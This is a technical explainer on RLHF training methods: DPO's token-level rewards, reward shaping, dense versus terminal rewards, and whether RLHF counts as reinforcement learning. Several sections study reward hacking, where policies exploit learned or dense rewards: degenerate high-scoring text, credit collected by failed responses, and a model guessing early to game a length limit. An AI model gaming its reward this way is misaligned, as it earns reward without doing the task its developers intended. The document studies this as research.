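The policy now also serves as a reward model, whose score for a response is $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio. If $\beta=0.1$ and training has made the preferred response ten times as probable as under the reference model and the other a tenth as probable, their scores differ by $0.1\times\log 100\approx 0.46$. The implied probability that a labeler chooses the preferred response is then 61%.

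### The same loss in the token-level MDP

In a bandit, the value of an action is simply its reward. The value of a token also depends on what the model writes next, so the token-level derivation needs an extra step. Rafailov and colleagues use the soft Bellman equation, which links the value of a token to the value of the prefix that it creates:

$$Q^*(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1}),$$

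$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_v e^{Q^*(s,v)/\beta},$$

with $V^*=0$ after the last token. An ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum over next tokens. The soft version replaces it with a smooth approximation because the entropy bonus in the objective makes the best policy random. That policy is $\pi^*(v\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,v)-V^*(s))/\beta}$, and combining it with the first equation gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

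When we add this up over a response, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}r(s_t,y_t)-V^*(x).$$

Summing the rewards and log-ratios over tokens gives the formula from the bandit derivation, so $V^*(x)$ cancels again and training uses the same loss. The new derivation only adds an interpretation of the individual terms. At the optimum, a token's scaled log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in value it causes, which is its advantage in the KL-penalized problem.

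In the example with two-token responses, AA earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The optimal policy then has these log-ratios:

| Response | Terminal reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +0.26 | +0.38 | 0.64 |
| AB | 0 | +0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| BA or BB | 0 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

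Each sum is the reward minus $V^*(x)=0.36$, so the gaps between responses are unchanged. But the opening A now has its own positive reward, and in AB the penalty falls on B, the token that made the response worse. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to every MDP with deterministic transitions. With random transitions, the intermediate values no longer cancel.

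### Why many token rewards fit the same preferences

The differences in $V^*$ are a case of potential-based reward shaping. One chooses any function $\Phi$ of the prefix, called a potential, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every response, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for all responses to a prompt. The predicted preferences therefore stay the same. The best policy also stays the same, as Ng and colleagues proved for MDPs in general in 1999.

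For text, the converse also holds. If two token-level rewards give every response the same total, each is a shaped version of the other, because each prefix can arise in only one way and we can define $\Phi$ as the running difference between the two rewards. Labelers who cared only about the ending and labelers who gave half their approval to a good opening could therefore make the same choices, and DPO would learn the same log-ratios from both. These log-ratios pick out one reward from this family, but they don't show which tokens the labelers had in mind.

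Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward, even if it was never trained on preference data. Log-ratios can therefore always be read as rewards, but whether DPO has learned useful rewards has to be tested empirically.

A potential must depend only on the prefix, and this condition is easy to break. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) spread a reward model's score over the tokens with SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. They argue that this is potential-based shaping. It preserves the total, but each token's share depends on later tokens. If such a method credited the whole reward of AA to the first A, the second token would have a return of zero whether it was A or B. PPO credits a token only with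 rewards from that point on, so it would not learn to finish with A.

Their results with PPO were mixed. They tested nine ways of spreading the score and measured how often each trained model beat the SFT model. On the HH data, all nine had higher win rates (51.0–57.6%) than the terminal reward (48.7%). On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the nine ranged from 51.1% to 64.8%, and only five did better than the terminal reward (57.6%).

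### Does DPO learn which tokens matter?

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate credit assignment by editing a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios of their DPO model changed mainly at the erroneous tokens and little elsewhere, even between the two errors. This is encouraging, but they present it as qualitative evidence. Both errors are artificial and glaring, and one example can't show how often the log-ratios would change at a subtler mistake or at a harmless word.

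Their other evidence comes from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of sampling one token. According to the formulas above, the most probable response under the optimal policy is also the one with the highest reward, once the reference model's log-probability is included. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on TL;DR, and GPT-4 compared its summaries of 256 test posts with the ones labelers had preferred. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell.

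The gain from beam search fits the theory but only weakly supports it. Beam search finds probable text under any language model, and it often improves short outputs from models trained without preferences. Running the same search on the SFT model would show how much DPO contributed. The decline with wider search is a case of over-optimization, in which raising an imperfect score further makes the actual results worse. Here, the search found long summaries whose log-ratio scores were too high.

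The log-ratios also do not work as absolute scores. For responses drawn from the reference model, their average is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less probable when the SFT model was trained on them.

Credit may also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the magnitudes of token log-ratios during a DPO run. The overall ranking of tokens moved steadily toward its final order, but the top fifth earlier in training overlapped only partly with the final top fifth. In a separate run, the paper tracked the credit weights that its own method learns. The early and final top fifths by weight overlapped by 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

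### Feeding DPO's log-ratios into PPO

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method that *DPO Meets PPO* proposes, uses a frozen DPO model $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ to reward the tokens that PPO samples:

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives the score of a 1-billion-parameter reward model. According to the paper, this helps prevent extremely long or short responses, which suggests that the DPO reward alone can be over-optimized in the same way as in the beam search.

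The main experiment started from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback. A language model judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, with length-adjusted win rates, and on Arena-Hard, with style-adjusted win rates. SimPO is another method that trains directly on preference pairs.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
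| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, token rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Reward model's score, with DPO used only for shaping | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 and 4.1 points, and it matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 result with about an eighth of the data. However, the two runs differed in several ways, including PPO's use of an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a higher policy learning rate.

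The last three rows are more informative. Moving all the rewards to the last token doesn't change any response's total, so the undiscounted objective stays the same, yet the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 27.00 to 21.09. The shaping run subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards at the last token, so the total (apart from the KL penalty) came only from the small reward model. It did about as well as RTO. The DPO rewards evidently helped because they arrived early, and their effect on the total was unimportant.

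If the objective is the same, any benefit from shaping must come through the estimator. Without discounting, the shaped return from token $t$ on is the original return minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so with $\lambda=1$ the potential only adds to the baseline. With an exact critic, shaping changes no advantage at any $\lambda$, because the critic learns $V-\Phi$ and the potentials cancel. Shaping can therefore help only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate.

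PPO critics are often inaccurate, and these runs relied heavily on theirs because they used $\lambda=0.95$. The DPO model provides an estimate of how well the response is going, which the critic would otherwise have to learn from finished responses. Some of the gain might therefore disappear with a higher $\lambda$ or one of the improved critics from later work.

This also suggests why DPO's token-level reward can be useful even if the model that supplies it and the model that learns from it share their initialization and training data, a question that *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) raises. The log-ratios contain no human judgements beyond those in the preference data, but they can still remove the need for PPO to learn the values by trial and error.

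A smaller test on TL;DR gives more reason to doubt the PPO baseline. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's in 67 of 100 cases. But PPO's summaries also lost to the SFT model's, winning only 41 of 100 comparisons, so PPO training had probably gone wrong.

### How many samples do token rewards save?

*DPO Meets PPO* also argues that learning from token-level rewards takes exponentially fewer samples. In its Proposition 3.2, a learner submits one response at a time to find the best response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $A$. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)$, where $\pi^*$ is a strong language model acting as the judge. The proposition assumes that the best response has probability at least $A^{-\xi}$ under $\pi^*$, where $\xi$ is usually much smaller than $H$.

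If the learner sees only the total reward, it may have to try all $A^H$ responses. If it sees every token's reward, $\log\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)$, then by the proposition $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ tries are enough. In the paper's example, $A=2$, $H=3$ and $\xi=1$, so the numbers are 8 and 4.

The following probabilities fit that case. The judge gives AAA a probability of 1/2 and AAB 1/4. The two responses that start with AB share 1/8, and the four that start with B share the remaining 1/8. An unlucky learner with token rewards could proceed like this:

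1. It tries BAB. The first token's reward shows that the prefix B has a probability of 1/8, and no continuation can be more probable than its prefix. All four responses that start with B are ruled out.
2. It tries ABA and finds that the prefix AB also has a probability of 1/8, which rules out two more.
3. It tries AAB, which has a probability of 1/4.
4. It tries AAA, which has a probability of 1/2 and is the best.

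With only total rewards, each try reveals the quality of one response and nothing about the others.

The proof contains a counting error that doesn't show up in the small example. It bounds the number of prefixes the learner must check by $A^{\xi+1}$, but such prefixes can occur at every position. For example, if $A=2$, $H=10$ and the judge gives each token of the best response a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of 0.60, so $\xi=1$ is still allowed. But the learner can choose a wrong token at any of the ten positions, so it may need 11 tries, more than the claimed maximum of 4. Counting position by position gives a bound of $H A^{\xi+1}$, or 40 here. This is far below the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible responses, so the main conclusion still holds.

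The token-level learner needs fewer tries because its rewards carry extra information, although the paper takes the proposition as evidence that the token-level MDP is superior to the bandit. If we keep the token-level MDP but give a reward of zero for the first $H-1$ tokens and $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)$ at the last, the learner needs $A^H$ tries, as in the bandit. Conversely, a bandit learner that received all $H$ token rewards as feedback on its one action could rule out the same prefixes as the token-level learner.

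The two reward signals compared here are shaped versions of each other, so even an equivalent reward can be useless for search. The judge's log-probabilities are useful for search because they are never positive, which means a prefix's running total can never rise as tokens are added. DPO's log-ratios can be positive, so a prefix with a low total may still lead to the response with the highest total. The proposition therefore doesn't cover the rewards that RTO uses. It also leaves out the difficulty of learning token rewards from comparisons of whole responses.

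In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study how much more data RL needs when only a response's total reward is observed, rather than the reward for each step. They fit step rewards that add up to each response's observed total, then pass them to an ordinary RL algorithm. If the data cover the states and actions that a good policy would visit, this method needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from the true step rewards.

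That condition is demanding for text because a prefix contains its whole history, so covering the final states means covering whole responses, as Jia and colleagues point out when they discuss DPO. Their theorem is consistent with the exponential gap in Proposition 3.2 because the theorem assumes data that already contain responses like the best ones, while the learner in the proposition starts with no data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends this kind of theory to response-level scores that combine the steps in other ways.

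Step labels can still help in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on step labels with ones trained on outcome labels by having each choose the best of 500 solutions to a math problem. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. However, a larger reward model supplied the step labels, so they contained information that a final answer lacks. The comparison also tested only the selection of solutions, not policy training.

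### What dense rewards cost

A dense reward can improve each update and still be a poor use of computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution to a math problem at five places and sampled four continuations from every cut. They gave each segment extra credit equal to the change in success rate across it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. For the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. At equal training time, it led by 7.8 points.

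Using a single continuation per cut reduced these deficits to 6.8 and 2.2 points. A learned critic needed no continuations. Used as a baseline, it ended 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal training time. In a longer experiment, none of four dense-reward variants beat GRPO at equal training time.

One of the four methods followed VinePPO and trailed by 1.1 points, although VinePPO had beaten GRPO in its original tests. Those tests used models fine-tuned on the task, a KL penalty and more continuations, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the newer study included all generated tokens and GPU-hours in its accounting and compared runs with the same prompts and random seeds. This is good evidence that the benefit of sampled values doesn't justify the extra compute in small models with short solutions.

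Singh and colleagues also tested log-ratios as rewards. They isolated the part of an update that no response-level reward could produce and compared it with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. The average cosine similarity was 0.84 for the sampled values but −0.01 for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, the same as for randomly shuffled credit. This is evidence against treating an arbitrary log-ratio as credit assignment, although the log-ratio from a model trained with DPO on preference pairs might do better.

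### Long tasks

The case for dense rewards is stronger when the model almost never solves the whole task. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), Fu, Frans and colleagues list the intermediate results in a reference solution. Another language model judges how many of them a partial response has reached, and each segment is rewarded for the increase in that number. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching all of them, so the policy can take a different route without losing reward.

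They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic math problems of increasing length. The table gives success rates in percent after 400 million training tokens.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Partial credit, one score per response | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Partial credit, per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |
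| Judge's view of each segment's logic | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

The row with one score per response has the extra information but treats the response as a single action, so it separates the benefit of the information from the benefit of crediting individual segments. At length 16, most of the improvement came from the information, which a bandit can use. Crediting individual segments was essential only at length 24, and at length 8 it did slightly worse than using the final answer alone.

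Fu and colleagues explain the trend by the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient. If a task has $n$ parts and the model solves each with probability $p$, the ratio for a reward on the final answer shrinks as $p^{n/2}$. For $p=0.8$, this factor is 0.41 with 8 parts and 0.07 with 24. With one partial-credit score per response, the ratio shrinks only as $n^{-1/2}$.

On real competition problems, the benefits were smaller. The method's success rate on the training problems was 25.8%, compared with 20.3% for GRPO. On two outside competitions, it scored 2.5 points higher than GRPO on one and 2.5 points lower on the other.

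### When models exploit dense rewards

A dense reward gives the policy more ways to earn reward without solving the task, and the risk depends largely on what the rewards add up to. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any fixed policy are safe to use as step rewards, but that its Q-values can lead to a bad policy. In text generation, the advantages add up to $R(x,y)-V(x)$, so extra steps don't raise the total unless they improve the final reward. Adding up Q-values instead counts the same chance of success again at every step. A response that keeps its chance of success at 0.8 for nine tokens and then fails would collect 7.2, while a correct two-token response with a 0.8 chance after its first token would collect only 1.8.

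Partial credit for reference steps lies between these cases. The rewards add up to the number of reference steps reached, so a failed response keeps the credit it earned, whereas potential-based shaping would subtract it at the end. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policy is unchanged if some policy can always reach the answer. Otherwise, a policy that reaches a few steps on every problem can receive more reward than one that solves only some of them. Rewarding each segment for sound logic is riskier still, because a step can be correct but useless. In their experiment, this reward did worse at every length than rewarding the final answer alone.

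The reward's weight also matters. When Singh and colleagues gave the sampled-value reward a large weight, accuracy ended 12.4 points below GRPO's, and the policy's KL divergence from the initial model was about 30 times as large as with a small weight. They suspect over-optimization, because the reward's direction still closely matched their reference gradient. Another possible cause is that they centered the credits within each response in this experiment. Centered credits sum to zero for both correct and incorrect responses, and with a large weight they can outweigh the signal from the final answer.

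The length limit can also create a shortcut. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had failed in all 16 attempts. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model learned to guess an answer early and stop. With a limit of 4,000, it never reached a correct answer in training, so all its reward came from intermediate points. It did better when later allowed 16,000 tokens.

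## The argument that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning

Because policies learn to exploit learned rewards, some researchers doubt that RLHF deserves to be called reinforcement learning. Others reach the same verdict for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the reward. Discussions often run three claims together:

- The reward model only imitates human judgement, so training against it has to stop early.
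- RLHF has no environment, since prompts come from a dataset and only the model's own tokens change the state.
- The token-level MDP is degenerate, and the updates amount to supervised fine-tuning on filtered responses.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

### A reward that imitates human judgement

The phrase "just barely RL" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher. His August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL* compares RLHF with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo played games and learned from who won. To train it with RLHF instead, researchers would show people pairs of board positions, ask which they like better, collect perhaps 100,000 answers and train a reward model to predict them. The program would then learn to reach positions that look good to people.

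Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail. A position that looks good may still lose the game. Worse, the reward model is a huge network trained on only some kinds of position, so it will accidentally give high scores to certain strange ones, and the optimizer will find them. In a language model, the result can be a response that repeats "the" over and over and still gets an excellent score. Developers can add such responses to the reward model's training data, but the optimizer then finds others, so developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

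This is a fair description of RLHF. The PPO runs that learned to leave out the spaces between words had found this kind of error. But the argument is about the quality of the reward, which is separate from whether the learning is RL. An RL algorithm maximizes whatever reward it receives, so a robot given a badly chosen reward still learns the wrong behavior by RL.

The quality of the reward is also separate from the question of an environment, as four familiar cases show:

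| | Reward learned from human judgements | Reward from the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than the learner also changes the state | Simulated robots trained on human comparisons in 2017 | AlphaGo |
| Only the learner's own tokens change the state | RLHF on single responses | Math problems with an answer checker |

The robots in the top left cell were barely doing RL by Karpathy's standard, even though they moved through a simulated physical world, while the math problems in the bottom right cell meet it without one.

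Karpathy concludes that RLHF is a net help in building an assistant but is less powerful than training on a real objective. Comparisons get more out of human labelers than demonstrations do, because most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can easily pick the best of several. A reward model that detects invented facts can also be used to train the policy to avoid them.

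### Prompts from a dataset

The claim that there is no environment appears in Lambert's textbook on RLHF, which lists the ways RLHF departs from standard RL. One is that "no state transitions exist", because a completion does not determine the next prompt.

Lambert's example of ordinary RL is a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F. It observes the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a reward when the temperature is within two degrees of the target. Its actions influence the temperature, but it doesn't control how fast the room heats or cools, so it has to learn from experience what switching the heater on will do. A language model writing a response doesn't have to learn the effects of its actions in this way, because the next state is always the current text plus the chosen token.

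The claim that RLHF has "no state transitions" is true only if the action is the whole response. If each token is an action, there are transitions, as Lambert acknowledges in a lecture on the same material. In both formulations, the model writes all the text that follows the prompt.

Whether this takes RLHF outside RL depends partly on how RL is defined. Researchers usually count contextual bandits as a branch of RL. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook covers them, but uses the term "full reinforcement learning problem" only for tasks in which actions also affect the next situation. By that usage, RLHF in the bandit formulation is RL but not the full problem.

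Like the token-level MDP, Go has deterministic rules that are known in advance, and its only reward arrives at the end of the game. Go differs in that an opponent changes the board between a player's moves, and the player can't be sure how.

On the other hand, AlphaGo played against versions of itself in RL training, so no information about the outside world came in. If RL required contact with an outside world, neither AlphaGo's training nor RLHF would count as RL.

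One-player puzzles also have no opponent. Turning a face of a Rubik's Cube has a predictable result, and the only natural reward comes when the cube is solved. A solver could choose the whole sequence of turns in advance and treat it as one action, as the bandit formulation treats a response. Researchers have nonetheless long used such puzzles as RL problems, because finding a good sequence is hard even when every step is predictable.

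In most RL, the learner uses trial and error to find out both how the environment responds to its actions and which actions yield high reward. When a language model responds to a fixed prompt, trial and error is needed only to find the actions that yield high reward, because the transitions are already known. The developer also has the reward model, and so could in principle compute the best policy without sampling. In practice there are far too many possible responses, so developers use RL to approximate this computation.

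### The case for calling it filtered fine-tuning

*RL in Name Only?*, by Soumya Rani Samineni and colleagues at Arizona State University, makes the most technical version of the argument. It concerns the way DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The paper identifies two "structural assumptions" in this set-up:

1. The state is nothing more than the sequence of actions so far, because each token simply joins the prefix.
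2. The only reward comes at the end, and the algorithm spreads it evenly over all the tokens of the response.

Samineni and colleagues argue that these assumptions together turn the MDP into a contextual bandit. As the model generates tokens, it is assembling one arm of the bandit rather than moving through an environment. They then derive the form that GRPO's update takes under these assumptions.

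They begin with the full GRPO objective and drop the KL term, citing other work in which it had little effect. Next they assume that every token's importance ratio stays within the clipping range, so that clipping plays no part. Since all the tokens in a response share one advantage, it can move outside the sum over tokens. Finally, with rewards of 0 and 1, all correct responses to a prompt have the same advantage $A^+$ and all wrong ones have the same advantage $A^-$. For $G$ responses with lengths $n_i$ and token ratios $w_{i,t}$, the gradient is

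$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\frac{A^+}{n_i}\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\omega_{i,t}+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\frac{A^-}{n_i}\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\omega_{i,t}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\omega_{i,t}$ is again the gradient of the token's log-probability. The part for correct responses is what supervised fine-tuning would compute if the model's own correct answers were the training examples, apart from the weights. The part for wrong responses does the reverse and makes them less probable.

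Samineni and colleagues therefore propose a simpler method, filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The current model writes several answers, a checker sorts them, and training raises the log-probability of the correct ones and lowers that of the wrong ones, with equal weights. They regard GRPO as essentially this method, and think its value comes from exploring with the current policy and filtering by outcome rather than from assigning credit to individual steps. They also suggest that current RL may only refine abilities the pretrained model already had.

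The derivation is correct under its assumptions, but it leaves out clipping, which large-scale training often needs. Without clipping, the Qwen team's mixture-of-experts model collapsed early whenever a batch was used for more than one update. The derivation therefore describes GRPO when the samples come from the current policy or a very recent one.

A more serious problem is that the derivation never uses the fact that states are sequences of actions. It needs only a reward of 0 or 1 at the end and one advantage for the whole episode. The same steps would work for a robot that succeeds or fails in a windy room, because the wind's probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters and drop out of the gradient. The result is about the estimator GRPO uses and doesn't show that the MDP is degenerate.

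Defining the state as a history also doesn't make an MDP degenerate. Gazi and colleagues point out that any process can be made to satisfy the Markov assumption this way. Spreading credit evenly across tokens is a choice of algorithm, since PPO assigns different advantages to different tokens in the same MDP with the same terminal reward.

### Results on grade-school math and Countdown

Samineni and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. The first was GSM8K, with 7,500 training problems and about 1,000 test problems. The second was Countdown, with 8,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, in which the model must combine three or four two-digit numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of test problems that two small Qwen2.5 models solved.

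| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, correct samples only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, wrong samples only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
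| Filtered fine-tuning, correct and wrong samples | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

The experiments with larger models used only GSM8K. Qwen3-8B started at 65.27% and reached 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with filtered fine-tuning on both kinds of sample. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct reached 82.4% with GRPO, 81.9% with PPO and 83.7% with the same filtered fine-tuning.

On GSM8K, GRPO and filtered fine-tuning on both kinds of sample score about the same. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of the difference between two methods is a little over 1 point at scores near 92% and about 2 points at scores between 40% and 80%, if their errors are independent. But GSM8K may be too easy to reveal a difference between the methods. The DeepSeek model scores 0.07% before training in the table of results, although DeepSeek had reported about 83% for the same model. Most likely, the model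 solved the problems but did not present its answers in the required format. If so, any method that teaches the format would end up near 83%.

The methods are less evenly matched on Countdown, a harder task. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 5.5 points higher than filtered fine-tuning that used both correct and incorrect samples, and 17.9 points higher than the version that used only correct ones. Filtered fine-tuning has no KL penalty, so GRPO without the penalty is the closer comparison. It led by 4.9 points with the larger model and by 4.6 with the smaller one. These gaps are more than twice the standard error, so the paper's term "comparable" is a little generous.

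After training on GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was also tested on MATH-500, a harder benchmark it had not been trained on. Filtered fine-tuning on both kinds of sample raised its score from 40.8% to 49.4%, but GRPO lowered it to 34.0%. A gap of about 15 points is hard to explain if the two methods are equivalent. Probably something went wrong in the GRPO run, and individual runs vary too much for scores alone to establish equivalence.

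### A policy gradient under another name

One can settle the relationship between the methods without experiments. Let $p$ be the probability that the current model solves a prompt, and give every correct response a weight $w^+$ and every wrong one a weight $w^-$. Raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of wrong ones are the same thing in total, since the two probabilities add up to 1:

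$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla p,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(1-R)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\nabla p.$$

The expected update is therefore $(w^+-w^-)\,\nabla p$. Ignoring the division by response length, this is REINFORCE with a baseline of $-w^-/(w^+-w^-)$, multiplied by a constant. The next table applies the formula to a prompt that the model solves a quarter of the time.

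| Method | Weight of a correct response | Weight of a wrong response | Equivalent baseline | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct samples only | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla p$ |
| Wrong samples only | 0 | −1 | 1 | $\nabla p$ |
| Both, equal weights | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | $2\nabla p$ |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.25 | $2.31\nabla p$ |

All four methods follow the gradient of the success rate, which is the objective in both the bandit and the token-level MDP formulations. For a single prompt, they differ only in step size and noise.

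Viewing the method as a policy gradient explains some results that are puzzling if it is a kind of imitation. On GSM8K, the models trained only on wrong answers did as well as the others and slightly better than those trained only on correct ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 22.67% to 76.04% with no correct examples to imitate. A policy gradient can learn from wrong answers alone because lowering the probability of failure raises the probability of success.

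It also suggests why the same method scored zero on Countdown. If nearly every sample is wrong, nearly every sample receives a weight of −1. Making one wrong answer less probable spreads its probability over all the other responses, most of which are wrong too. The useful part of the update is still present on average, but it is too small compared with the noise. A baseline close to the model's success rate avoids this. The Countdown results fit this explanation. Using only correct samples (a baseline of 0) worked better than equal weights for the smaller model, which solved fewer problems, and worse for the larger one.

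The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also fails for wrong samples. Training on a fixed set of wrong answers could lower their log-probabilities forever, because the loss would have no minimum. When the samples come from the current policy, an answer that has become improbable stops appearing, so training stops pushing its probability down. The method therefore depends on drawing new samples as the policy changes, a defining feature of policy-gradient RL that ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks.

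AlphaGo itself learned in nearly the same way. In the RL stage described in its 2016 paper, DeepMind gave every move by a game's winner a weight of +1 and every move by the loser a weight of −1. It later subtracted a value network's estimate as a baseline, which helped a little. The stage started from a network trained to imitate human moves, much as RLHF starts from the SFT model. AlphaGo's playing strength also came from its value network and search, but if weighting whole episodes by their outcome is RL in name only, then the training of AlphaGo's policy network was too.

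The suggestion that RL merely refines existing abilities doesn't follow from the derivation either. Any policy gradient method can reinforce only what the policy samples. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score on Countdown stayed at zero with every method. But when successes are rare rather than absent, repeated updates can make them common, as they did for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Whether the result is a new ability or a refinement is a question about language models that the derivation can't settle.

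### What the model gains from its own samples

If the environment adds no information, it is reasonable to ask why developers use RL. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem in terms of information theory. In RLHF, a reward model scores new responses, and all its information about people's preferences comes from a fixed set of comparisons. By the data-processing inequality, sampling and scoring more responses cannot add to that information. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore be enough.

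Under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy. One theorem in the paper assumes that the available reward functions correspond exactly to the available policies, with each response's reward equal to the sum of some policy's token log-probabilities. If both stages of training find the exact optimum, fitting a reward model and then applying RL with an entropy bonus gives the policy that maximizes the likelihood of the comparisons. A second theorem gives the same result for DPO and RL with a KL penalty, as long as the network can represent the best policies.

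Online and offline preference training differ in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR and used DPO as the optimizer in every run, so that only the data differed. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, the current policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The online version had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when the researchers reduced the amount of human data. So a model can improve substantially by training on its own samples, with no environment and no new human judgements.

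The paper then tries to rule out possible explanations. If additional samples made optimization easier, more of them should help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. To test whether reward models make better use of varied data, the researchers built a narrow dataset of only the SFT model's own summaries. With this dataset, online training from the SFT model did no better than offline training, but a round of online training that started from the offline model still improved that model.

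Reward models that score a whole response also predicted held-out comparisons better than models that add up token scores, although both had the same starting point and data. This fits the token-level account of DPO, in which a token's log-ratio has to reflect everything likely to follow it and is therefore harder to learn than one score for a finished summary.

Swamy and colleagues think this difference between judging and writing is the explanation. Recognizing a good summary may take only a simple rule, while the policy that produces one is complicated. Learning the rule first and then searching for a policy that satisfies it is easier than learning the policy directly from the comparisons. Karpathy makes a similar point about human labelers and poems, but in Swamy and colleagues' case the judge and the writer are networks of the same size.

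If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, and online training then improved the win rate by about 1 point at best. In the second test, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference summary for each post, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training did not improve the score, although further offline training raised it slightly, which shows that improvement was possible.

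These tests are sensible, but they cover only one task and one family of small models, and the two-word experiment changed the labelers and training data as well as the length. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation has the least evidence against it.

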